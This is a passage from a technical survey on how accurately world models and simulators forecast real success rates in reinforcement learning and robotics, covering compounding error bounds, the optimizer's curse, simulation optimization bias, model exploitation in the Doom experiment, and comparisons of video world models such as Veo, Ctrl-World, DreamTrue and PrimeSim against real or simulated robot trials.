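Jiang argues that researchers may have misidentified the cause of runaway errors. The linear growth in error given by the lemma is the best that methods learning from one-step data can achieve in general, and many methods that use no world model do no better. If world models are especially prone to runaway errors, the likely cause is that their one-step error is not the kind the lemma requires to be small.

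The lemma's error term, ε_T, measures misplaced probability. Many developers instead train a model to predict a single next state and penalise its distance from the real one. Suppose such a model always predicts that the robot will be 1 millimetre to the left of where it ends up. The distance is tiny, but the model has put all its probability on a state that doesn't occur. ε_T is therefore 2, its maximum, and the lemma gives no useful guarantee even for a short task. Jiang cites Talvitie's impossible images as evidence of misplaced probability, because a model with little of it would produce real images most of the time.

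Training on distance can still work if nearby states have similar chances of success. On a wide pavement, a robot 1 millimetre further left is almost as likely to arrive, but at the edge of a kerb that millimetre could make it fall. The chances of success need to vary smoothly within the model, where a developer can examine them.

Jiang's view has some theoretical support. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) trains models by maximum likelihood, which means training them to give high probability to what actually happened. It derives limits on how much reward an agent loses through imperfect learning, and these limits depend little or not at all on the length of the task. They support the argument about training, but they don't show that a forecast for a fixed policy will be accurate, because they apply to agents that plan with the model.

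Jiang offers this as one possible explanation, and it fits the runaway cases better than it fits the delivery example. The robot's model misplaces only 1% of the probability per step, which is the kind of error the lemma measures, but that error still grows to 24 points over 50 steps. Better training could reduce the one-step error, but any remaining error can still accumulate.

### What the bounds do not give

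The bounds limit the size of the error but not its direction, because they stay the same if the real world and the model are swapped. With a forecast of 61% and a limit of 39.5 points, the real success rate could be anywhere from 21% to 100%. An operator therefore can't use the bound to decide whether to raise or lower the forecast.

In some models, the errors tend to go in the same direction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a compressed description of camera images and predict how it changes. In four simulated movement tasks, rollouts drifted towards situations that were common in the training data. These tended to be situations where the agent was doing well, so the predicted rewards were too high on average. The policies had trained inside the same models, so model exploitation may account for some of the overestimate.

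To use a bound, the agent needs a value for ε_T, which it rarely has. A common substitute is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. In tests by Berger and colleagues, disagreement was high when a rollout began in an unfamiliar situation, but it soon fell to normal levels while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing.

Disagreement worked better for the four-legged robot, where Singh found that it was good at identifying which predictions had larger errors, but not at estimating how large they were. A range of one standard deviation, which should contain about 68% of the errors, contained only 4.6% after 100 steps. The released software restarted all five predictors from their average prediction at every step, which kept them artificially close together. Letting each one continue from its own prediction raised the share to 33%. Rescaling the ranges against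 recorded data brought the share close to 68% for the released model, but large errors were still more common than the ranges implied.

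## Why choosing the best-looking plan makes the forecast too high

Errors in a world model can make the forecast for a fixed plan too high or too low. An agent that compares several plans and picks the one with the highest forecast tends to pick one that the errors made look better than it is. Because of this selection bias, the forecast for the chosen plan is too high on average, even if the simulator favours no plan over another.

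### Ten equally good plans

Suppose the delivery robot has ten possible routes, and each succeeds 50% of the time. It simulates each route 25 times, which gives every estimate a standard error of 10 percentage points. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The route with the highest estimate therefore gets a forecast of about 65%, even though it still succeeds only 50% of the time.

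| Plans compared | Average forecast for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 82% |

The cargo-carrying agent that Conlon and colleagues built chose whichever of three goals looked best. If the goals had been equally good, errors of 10 points would have made its forecast about 8 points too high.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. They showed that people who take the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

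The right fix depends on where the errors come from. Here they come from having only 25 runs per route, so the robot can simulate the chosen route again and count only the new runs. A thousand new runs would give a forecast close to 50%. But suppose the 10-point errors come from the map, which might show kerbs too low on some streets and too high on others. New runs on the same map would repeat those errors, and the forecast would stay at about 65%.

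Errors that all the routes share do not cause selection bias. If a map makes every route look 10 points too easy, the forecast is 10 points too high, but the agent still chooses the same route. If half the variance in the errors is shared by all the routes, selection adds about 11 points to the forecast instead of 15.

Suppose the routes' real success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%, and the simulator's errors have the same spread. The route with the highest forecast then has an average forecast of about 72% and a real success rate of about 61%. Simulating still helps, because a route picked at random succeeds only 50% of the time, but half of the chosen route's apparent advantage is error. If one route succeeds 85% of the time and the other nine 50%, the chosen route's forecast is only about 2 points too high, because the best route usually has the highest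 forecast.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for all the options, and to move it further when the errors are larger compared with the real differences. In the example with equal spreads, the robot should halve the winner's distance from 50%, which turns 72% into the correct 61%. To do this, it needs a measure of how large its map's errors are, which it can get only from real trials.

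### Simulation optimization bias

Training a policy also involves choosing, but from a vast number of possible network settings instead of ten routes. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) analysed this choice for robots trained in randomised simulators. A roboticist who doesn't know the exact friction or weight of a robot's parts can train it in many simulators with different values, so that the policy doesn't depend on one set. Each set of values defines a domain, ξ. A policy with settings θ has an expected reward J(θ, ξ) in that domain, and J(θ) is the average over all domains. Training can use only n sampled domains, so it searches for the policy with the highest average over those, Ĵₙ(θ).

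Suppose the pavement is equally likely to be dry or wet. Route A succeeds 80% of the time on dry pavement and 40% on wet, and route B's rates are reversed, so both succeed 60% of the time overall. A robot that samples the conditions once picks the route that suits them and forecasts 80%. With two samples the forecast averages 70%, with ten it averages 65%, and with a hundred about 62%.

Muratore and colleagues call the difference the simulation optimization bias:

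b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

Both maxima are over all policies, and E is the average over possible samples of domains. To see why b can't be negative, let θ* be the policy that is really best. On any sample, the top-scoring policy scores at least as well as θ* does:

max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*)

Averaging both sides over all possible samples turns the left side into the first term of b. The right side becomes J(θ*), the second term, because a sample average is right on average for any fixed policy. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function, such as a maximum, is at least the function of the average. Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected value of the sample optimum never rises as n grows, and they credit Hobbs and Hepenstal with a similar 1989 proof for linear programs.

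The forecast can exceed the chosen policy's real performance by more than the bias b, because b compares the forecast with the performance of the best possible policy, and the chosen policy may be worse. The total overestimate is b plus the optimality gap, which is the difference in real performance between the best possible policy and the chosen one.

The proof assumes that the sampled domains come from the same distribution as the domain where the robot will work. If tomorrow is icy and none of the simulators includes ice, more samples only improve the estimate for dry and wet days. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that this assumption holds for a real robot.

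### Using the bias to decide when to stop training

Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates the optimality gap and keeps training until the estimate is small enough. Each round has four steps:

1. SPOTA draws a set of simulators at random and trains a candidate policy on them.
2. It draws several fresh sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's own simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and records how much better the reference does.
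4. It computes an upper confidence limit for the average difference. If the limit is at or below a threshold set by the user, training stops. Otherwise the next round begins with more simulators.

The reference policies have an advantage because they trained on the simulators used for the comparison. In expectation, the measured gap equals the candidate's true gap plus the simulation optimization bias. Neither can be negative, so a small measured gap suggests that both are small. But reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best policy, so the reference policies may be poor, which can make the measured gap too low. When a reference does worse than the candidate on the reference's own simulators, SPOTA looks for another reference that does better, and if there is none, it counts the difference as zero.

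The threshold limits how much reward the candidate loses compared with the best policy for simulators of this kind. It doesn't correct the success forecast, since even the best policy might usually fail. To correct the forecast, a developer could test the finished policy on simulators that weren't used to train it. This would remove the bias from sampling domains, but not the error from leaving ice out of the simulators.

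Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two real machines. One tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to the centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They ran each policy 40 times on the first machine and 10 times on the second. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in that simulator, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Policies trained in randomised simulators worked on the real machines in most cases.

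This is good evidence for randomised training but weaker evidence for the stopping rule, because some of the successful policies came from EPOpt, a method that randomises its simulators but doesn't use the rule. All the policies had a larger sim-to-real gap on the cart. The researchers suspected the cause was wear on a plastic gear, which the simulators did not model. If they were right, the real cart was outside the distribution that the proof assumes.

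### The agent that stopped the monsters firing

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the best-known example of model exploitation, where a policy depends on its world model's mistakes. The agent played a level of the video game Doom in which it had to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). The task counts as solved if the average over 100 games is above 750 (about 20 seconds). The times in seconds are from the longer version of the paper, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018).

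The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. Together, the networks formed a playable copy of the game. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable values then trained entirely inside the copy. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly changed these values and favoured the versions that survived longest, so each round selected controllers by their simulated score.

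The second network predicts a range of possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly it picks one. A low temperature nearly always gives the most likely image, while a temperature above 1 adds more randomness than the network learned from the recordings. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures, then tested each agent in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the game | Overestimate |
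|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier entry | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived almost to the time limit in its world model but did no better than a random policy in the game. Anyone who used the simulated scores to predict which agents would pass 750 would have been wrong about three of the five. The first two were predicted to pass but failed, and the last narrowly passed despite a simulated score of 732.

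In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. Its movements could also make a fireball disappear as it began to form. The player's movements have no such effect in the real game. The world model had learned only from random play, so its predictions could be wrong for a player who moved in a deliberate pattern. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made it easier for the controller to find movements that led the network to predict no harm.

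The failure at temperature 0.10 has a simpler cause. The network represents the next image as a mixture of several possibilities, and a monster starting to fire is one of the less likely ones. At such a low temperature, the network never selects that possibility, so the monsters don't fire whatever the agent does. Any policy, even a random one, would score close to 2,100. The score of 2086 therefore comes mostly from an ordinary world-model error, although people often cite the experiment as an example of model exploitation.

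Extra randomness helps because it makes the monsters fire and makes the trick unreliable. A movement that prevented a fireball in one run may not prevent it in the next, so the agent has to learn to dodge. But randomness also makes the simulated game harder than the real one, because fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. With the randomness set to 1.15, this added difficulty outweighed any remaining optimism in the forecast, and the agent survived longer in the real game than in the simulated one.

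The temperature of 1.15 produced the best agent, but the forecast was inaccurate. Simulated and real scores were closest at 1.30, where they differed by only 21 steps. The simulated scores alone didn't show that either temperature was a good choice, so the researchers had to test the agents in the real game.

### When a world model reverses the order of two policies

In the table, the agent with the highest simulated score had the lowest score in the game. But each temperature makes a different world model, so the ranking didn't come from a single model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a single model ranks policies in the wrong order. It calls a model exploitable if some policy A has a higher expected reward than some policy B in reality but a lower one in the model.

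For example, the main road might succeed 70% of the time and a short cut 60%, while the map's forecasts are 75% for the main road and 80% for the short cut. The map is exploitable because it ranks the worse route higher. A map that overrates every route by 20 points gets every forecast wrong but is not exploitable in this sense, because it still ranks the routes correctly.

According to the main theorem, exploitation is almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough to contain some policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Any world model then ranks at least one pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. The only exceptions are a model that ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality, and the trivial case where all the policies have the same expected reward in the model or in reality.

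The proof uses small changes to a policy. If the real reward and the modelled reward always increase fastest in the same direction, they rank all the policies in the same order. If the directions differ at some policy, some small change to it raises the modelled reward and lowers the real one, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair.

The theorem still holds when we consider only good policies, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward, or only policies that choose nearly the same action every time. It doesn't apply to a short list, such as the robot's ten routes, where a flawed map may still rank the routes correctly. But the paper found no simple condition that guarantees a correct ranking for such lists.

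The result is less alarming than the title because it proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that training will find one or that the difference will matter. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern. The proofs cover only worlds with finitely many states and actions.

### The safe horizon

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* sets a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if A beats B by more than ε in reality and B beats A by more than ε in the model. The paper then gives the longest effective horizon, or number of steps that matter, for which no such reversal can occur:

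H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest share of probability the model misplaces for any state and action, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If a reversal is larger than ε in both directions, the model must be wrong by more than ε about at least one of the two policies. The tight version of the simulation lemma rules out an error that large up to H steps. The table gives the safe horizon in whole steps.

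| Tolerated reversal ε | 1% misplaced per step | 0.1% misplaced per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 32 |
| 5 | 25 | 73 |
| 10 | 37 | 105 |

Making the model ten times as accurate only about triples the safe horizon. The delivery robot's model of kerb slips misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. With a tolerance of one step's full reward, its safe horizon is 11 steps, but the trip takes 50.

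H describes the worst case, as does the bound it is based on. Most models will be safe for longer than H, but the robot can't tell how much longer without knowing more about where its model's errors are.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

Most remedies for exploitation aim to produce a policy that works in reality, and they can affect the forecast quite differently. A common approach keeps simulated runs away from situations where the model lacks data. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, train several networks on the same robot's data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that data is lacking. They cut off a simulated run when the uncertainty at one step passes a limit, or when the total uncertainty over the run passes a second limit, which catches small errors that build up.

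They report that this method taught a fast, unstable one-wheeled robot to race after 11 minutes of real driving, and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. This shows that the policy worked, but not that its simulated results matched its real ones.

Stopping simulated runs early also leaves the forecaster without their outcomes. Suppose the delivery robot starts 1,000 simulated trips and stops 300 of them because the model's predictions have become too uncertain. Of the other 700, 630 succeed. If the robot reports a success rate of 90%, it assumes that the unfinished trips would have succeeded just as often, which is doubtful because they led into unfamiliar situations. If the model is right about the finished trips, the simulated success rate could be from 63% to 93%, depending on how many of the unfinished trips would have succeeded. The robot should report that range.

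The method also depends on disagreement being high where the model is wrong. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement could return to normal while the errors kept growing. But their models worked from compressed camera images, whereas Frauenknecht and colleagues concentrate on robots that measure their own position and movement directly.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A pessimistic penalty gives uncertain plans a lower score instead of leaving them unfinished. MOReL, a 2020 method described in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, sends the agent to a dead end whenever the model's prediction of the next step is too uncertain. In the delivery example, this would count all 300 unfinished trips as failures and give a forecast of 63%.

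That can be a sensible figure for choosing between routes, because a route can't be chosen just for passing through places the model has no information about. But it is a lower limit on the probability of success, and an operator who reads it as the probability itself may cancel trips that would have gone well. The added randomness in the Doom experiment had a similar effect at 1.15.

Penalties don't always improve behaviour either. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) subtracts a penalty when several networks' estimates of a plan's reward differ. Adding the same penalty to an existing planner, TD-MPC2, lowered its performance in all three groups of tasks. Removing it from Dream-MPC slightly reduced the scores on three of four test tasks but raised the success rate on the fourth from 67% to 100%.

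The disagreement itself may be more useful to a forecaster than the penalty. In a difficult task with a simulated running dog, Spieler and Behnke found that episodes with more disagreement had much lower rewards, with a rank correlation of −0.80 when using their planner. The correlation between disagreement and the size of the error in the predicted reward was weaker, at 0.46. Disagreement may therefore help identify attempts that are likely to fail, even if it doesn't show how far to lower the forecast.

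### Short plans

A simpler precaution is to simulate only a few steps ahead, which limits how far errors can build up. Dream-MPC, for example, simulates five short sequences of actions that its policy suggests, adjusts them to increase the predicted reward, and carries out only the first action of the best one. Then it plans again from the new situation.

Spieler and Behnke checked whether their planner exploited model errors by comparing predicted and actual rewards on a task where a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. The version they tested looks 15 steps ahead. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the average difference was small. They suggest that the short horizon prevented large errors and that replanning corrected some of the smaller ones. It may also help that the planner compares only five sequences, because picking from 1,000 would give it many more chances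 to pick a favourable error.

This is encouraging because it measures the gap directly and finds little sign of exploitation. But it covers only one task, and the researchers warn that their models may be less accurate on others. Predicting the next 15 steps accurately is also much easier than forecasting whether a whole task will succeed. The delivery robot might predict the next few metres almost perfectly and still be wrong about whether it will reach the customer.

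Planners with a short horizon usually estimate the reward beyond it with a separate network, called a value function, which has errors of its own. On the running-dog task, TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. Frauenknecht and colleagues also point out that short horizons can lead to short-sighted decisions. For example, a robot that looks only a few steps ahead may take the smoother pavement and end up at a locked gate.

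### Training the simulator against its exploiters

Unlike the other remedies, which try to avoid the world model's errors, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) trains the model to remove the errors that a policy could exploit. It treats training as a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose simulated reward differs most from its real reward, and the other changes the model to make that largest difference as small as possible.

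This goal suits forecasting well. If the largest difference for any policy is 5 points, choosing the best-looking policy can't inflate the forecast by more than 5 points, no matter how many policies the agent compares. The goal also covers forecasts that are too low, because the difference counts in both directions.

Searching through every policy is impractical, so the algorithm instead trains a network, called a critic, to tell real next states from simulated ones. The critic's output shows where the model is wrong. The algorithm then rewards a second policy for reaching those places in the real environment, and trains the model on the data collected there. Dann and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the largest reward this second policy could earn limits the largest possible difference in the original game.

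They compared the method with ordinary training on five control tasks whose starting data contained few difficult situations, such as a foot hitting the ground. In those situations, the new models' prediction errors were smaller by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error fell in four of the tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 in the fifth, a pendulum, because the model lost some accuracy in easy situations.

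In a second experiment, new policies trained only in the finished simulators. Those trained in the error-seeking method's simulators came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks, while those trained in the ordinary simulators failed in three. The two methods had also collected different data, since the ordinary one used a policy that looked for reward rather than errors. The "real" environments in these tests were simulators too, where a fall does no damage. To collect the same kind of data, a delivery robot would have to drive over the kerbs its map gets wrong, and the more dangerous the error, the riskier it would be to collect the data that corrects it.

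## How closely simulated success rates match real ones in robotics

Researchers check a simulated success rate by running the same policy from the same starting positions in a simulation and on a real robot, then comparing the two rates. Most recent work of this kind involves robot arms that handle objects on a table.

### Physics simulators and video world models

A physics simulator is a program that stores the shape, position, weight and friction of every object in a scene. At each time step, it draws what the robot's cameras would see and passes the image to the policy. The policy returns a movement, and the simulator calculates how the arm and anything it touches will move. A line of code can check whether the robot succeeded, because the simulator stores each object's exact position.

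Much of the recent work builds on SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes that Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues released in 2024. It tests policies trained only on data from real robots. These policies can fail in a simulator simply because the images look unfamiliar or the arm responds differently. To make the images look more familiar, SIMPLER puts a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated arm and objects. To make the arm respond more realistically, its developers replayed a real arm's recorded movements in the simulator and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed the same path.

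This takes a lot of manual work. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* that matching the images can take months and that soft objects are especially hard to simulate. Their team at Google DeepMind instead used a video world model, which learns from recordings how a scene changes when the robot moves. The policy receives the latest image from each camera and outputs the robot's next movements, often about a second's worth. The world model then generates the images that the cameras would record during those movements, and the cycle repeats.

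A video world model has no list of object positions, so code can't look up whether a cup is on a plate. A judge has to decide from the generated images whether the robot succeeded, which adds another source of error.

### Mean maximum rank violation

A correlation doesn't show how costly a simulator's ranking mistakes would be. SIMPLER's developers therefore also used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For n policies with real success rates R₁ to Rₙ, it is:

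MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

For each policy i, the maximum is the largest difference in real success rate between i and any policy j that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to i, or zero if there is no such policy. The researcher then averages these maximums over all policies.

| Policy | Real rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 62% |
| B | 55% | 80% | 60% |
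| C | 60% | 75% | 70% |

Simulator 1 reverses B and C, whose real success rates differ by 5 points. The worst mistakes are 0 points for A, 5 for B and 5 for C, which average to an MMRV of 0.033. Simulator 2 reverses A and B, giving an MMRV of 0.167. It puts them only 2 points apart, but choosing A over B on that basis would lower the real success rate by 25 points.

Simulator 1 has the better MMRV even though it overrates every policy by 15 to 25 points. MMRV, like correlation, doesn't measure how close the simulated success rates are to the real ones. It also can't exceed the range of the real rates, so a value of 0.01 is unimpressive if those rates are all within 2 points of each other.

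### The Veo study

Choromanski and colleagues further trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings so that it could generate images from a starting image and a series of robot poses. It produces four camera views at once: one from above, one from the side and one from each wrist of the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot.

Researchers tested eight versions of a vision-language-action policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They varied the objects' positions, the clutter and the background, and reworded the instructions, added typos or switched to another language. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests in altered scenes.

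The world model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. A developer could have used them to choose a policy, but not to estimate how often it would succeed. The real rates are also approximate, since 80 trials give a 95% confidence interval of about 11 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time.

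The altered scenes were a harder test because they contained things the policies had not seen in training. The researchers used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They edited only the overhead image and used another version of Veo to generate the other three views. Then they built the same scenes on a real table. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the world model predicted that extra toys would affect its success rate least, a new background more, and a new object most. The real trials followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06, although the predicted rates were again too low.

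The videos also helped explain failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which was more familiar. In another scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. The researchers reproduced the unsafe behaviour with real props. Such a forecast can be useful even if the predicted success rate is wrong, because it identifies a specific failure to look for.

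To explain the low rates, the paper refers readers to its discussion of limitations, which doesn't single out a cause. The most likely cause discussed there is inaccurate simulation of contact, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. If the model often gets contact wrong, grasps that would work on the real robot can fail in simulation. The eight-second limit would also lower the forecast for any task that the real robot had longer to finish. The study doesn't measure how much either problem contributed.

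### World models that overrate weak policies

Other video world models have made robots look too successful, often by showing a failed grasp as a completed one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, counted these mistakes. They ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin, a physics simulator, and recorded 240 attempts, of which 96 succeeded. They then gave the recorded actions to their own video world model, also called DreamTrue, and to a common baseline, Ctrl-World. People who didn't know which model had made each video judged the outcomes by majority vote.

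| World model | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | 5.4 points too high |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | 0.4 points too high |

DreamTrue's overall simulated success rate almost exactly matched the real one, partly because its mistakes, on 23 of the 240 attempts, cancelled out. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and setting, its simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World.

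A short formula shows why weak policies are easier to overrate. Let p be the real success rate, a the share of failed attempts that the world model and judge count as successes, and b the share of successful attempts that they count as failures. Then:

forecast − real rate = (1 − p)a − pb

As a policy's real success rate rises, weight shifts from the first term to the second. For Ctrl-World, p was 40%, a was 18.1% and b was 13.5%, which gives the 5.4 points in the table. With the same a and b, it would overrate a policy that succeeds 10% of the time by 15 points and underrate one that succeeds 90% of the time by 10. In practice, a and b vary between tasks and policies. Li and colleagues fitted a line to Ctrl-World's results that was about 9 points too high where the real rate was zero and almost right where it was 100%.

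The same formula applies to the earlier result from Quevedo and colleagues, whose world model predicted a 50% success rate for a policy that succeeded 9% of the time. To produce that forecast, the model and its judge must have counted at least 45% of the failures as successes.

Li and colleagues replayed fixed actions, so their policies couldn't react to the generated images. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let the policies react. They compared video world models with the LIBERO simulator, using copies of a policy saved at different stages of training (checkpoints). Ctrl-World and the researchers' own model before its final training stage both overestimated the policies' success rates, especially for weaker checkpoints, which made weak and strong checkpoints look more alike than they were.

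One checkpoint of a policy called π₀ succeeded in 42% of its attempts to turn on a stove. The researchers' original model forecast 58%, Ctrl-World forecast 54%, and the finished model, GroundedDream, forecast 50%. Across all the π₀ checkpoints and tasks, GroundedDream's forecasts had a correlation of 0.96 with the simulator's results, compared with 0.82 for the original model and 0.89 for Ctrl-World.

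An optimistic forecast can also hide the effect of a change in the scene. Liu and colleagues moved a bowl outside the area where it had stood in the world models' final training data, without changing the policy. In one task, the policy's actual success rate fell by 68 percentage points, while the original model predicted a fall of 24 points and GroundedDream predicted 60. Averaged over two tasks, the original model's error grew from 12 points to 28 when the bowl moved, while GroundedDream's stayed at 6. Each rate comes from only 25 attempts, so a single attempt changes it by 4 points, but the original model's error in the first task is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

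In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) compared how policies scored in simulation and on real robots. They tested checkpoints of four types of policy on four tasks, with 20 starting positions for each task, and measured task scores such as the number of pieces swept into a tray. The simulated and real scores correlated strongly, but the simulated scores tended to be slightly higher than the real ones in every task except pushing a T-shaped block.

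*Persistent Robot World Models* also compares simulated success rates with real ones, using Ctrl-World and PersistWorld, a version of Ctrl-World trained further on its own rollouts. Across three tasks and three policies, the extra training raised the correlation only from 0.80 to 0.82 but cut the MMRV from 0.053 to 0.006, which means PersistWorld ranked the policies almost perfectly.

### Training on successful demonstrations

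Li et al. and Liu et al. suggest the same cause for this optimism. Many robot recordings are demonstrations by people operating the arm by remote control, and most of these demonstrations succeed. A model trained on them therefore gets many examples of objects rising with a closed gripper and few of objects slipping out or staying on the table.

Suppose the gripper misses the object in 2% of the recorded grasps. A model that always shows the object rising is right 98% of the time on this data. But if a weak policy misses 60% of its grasps, the same model shows all of those misses as successes. The model's accuracy on the recordings does little to reveal this error, because the recordings were made by good operators who rarely missed.

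Both groups therefore trained their models on more failures. Liu and colleagues added recordings of policies that sometimes failed and also trained the model on its own generated images. Together, these changes raised the AUROC of the judge's scores for the generated videos from 0.71 to 0.79, but the gain from the failures alone is unknown. A further stage, which compared whole generated rollouts with recorded ones, raised the AUROC to 0.85.

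Li and colleagues had no recordings of the failures they wanted. They altered the robot's recorded movements so that it might miss an object, and had the world model generate video of the result. Nobody knew exactly what the right video would look like, but an object that floats up after a missed grasp is clearly wrong. They trained a second network to spot such defects, using videos that people had labelled, and rewarded the world model for avoiding them. In tests with altered movements, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%. They didn't include the model from before this training in their test of policy success rates, so some of DreamTrue's advantage over Ctrl-World may come from other differences.

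The explanation is plausible but doesn't cover every case. Wang and colleagues trained their world model on "play" recordings, in which an operator moves objects around without demonstrating a task, and its scores were still slightly too high. PrimeSim learned mainly from 30,110 hours of demonstrations, yet it was quite accurate.

### A world model that underrates strong policies

*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of a policy whose success rates in the LIBERO simulator ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. Each version started from the same 300 situations in LIBERO and in a video world model, and reacted to the images it received. The world model ranked all eight versions correctly. Its success rates had a correlation of 0.99 with LIBERO's and differed from them by 2.8 percentage points on average and never by more than 7.

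The researchers ran the same test on Wan2.2, a publicly available video model, after further training it on LIBERO recordings. Its correlation was high, at 0.91, but it seriously underrated the three best policies.

| Success rate in LIBERO | Forecast from Wan2.2 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | −12.0 points |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | −12.7 points |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | −18.3 points |

The best policy got the lowest forecast of the three. It must have succeeded in LIBERO but failed in the world model from at least 55 of the 300 starting situations. Strong policies succeed more often, so a world model that often turns good grasps into failures will underrate them most. The world model's images may also have caused the policy to move badly. Davies and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they note that this kind of error makes a world model much less useful for choosing the best checkpoint.

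The researchers also trained a policy inside PrimeSim for 200 steps. Its success rate in LIBERO rose 11.5 points, from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimate rose by almost the same amount, 11.8 points, from 60.1% to 71.9%. If the policy had mainly learned to exploit errors in PrimeSim, the estimate should have risen much faster than the rate in LIBERO. The training was short, so a longer run could still turn out differently.

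### The results side by side

Tests marked with an asterisk replayed recorded actions. In the others, the policy reacted to the generated images. The GroundedDream rows give the correlations for π₀.

| World model | Policies | Trials | Correlation | Mean gap | Direction of error | Success judge | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | 8 | 80 per policy | Strong | – | Too low | People | Real robot |
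| Interactive World Simulator | Checkpoints of 4 types | 20 per task and policy | Strong | – | Slightly too high in 3 of 4 tasks | Task score | Real robot |
| PersistWorld | 3 | – | 0.82 | – | – | Progress score | Real robot |
| Ctrl-World, same test | 3 | – | 0.80 | – | – | Progress score | Real robot |
| PrimeSim | 8 | 300 per policy | 0.99 | 2.8 points | No error above 7 points | Image classifier | Simulator |
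| Wan2.2, same test | 8 | 300 per policy | 0.91 | 8.3 points | Too low for strong policies | Image classifier | Simulator |
| GroundedDream | Checkpoints of π₀ | 50 per task and checkpoint | 0.96 | – | Less optimistic than the other two | Video classifier | Simulator |
| Original model, same test | Checkpoints of π₀ | 50 per task and checkpoint | 0.82 | – | Too high | Video classifier | Simulator |
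| Ctrl-World, same test | Checkpoints of π₀ | 50 per task and checkpoint | 0.89 | – | Too high | Video classifier | Simulator |
| DreamTrue* | 4 | 60 per policy | 0.96 | 7.1 points | 0.4 points too high | People | Simulator |
| Ctrl-World, same test* | 4 | 60 per policy | 0.86 | 12.9 points | 5.4 points too high | People | Simulator |

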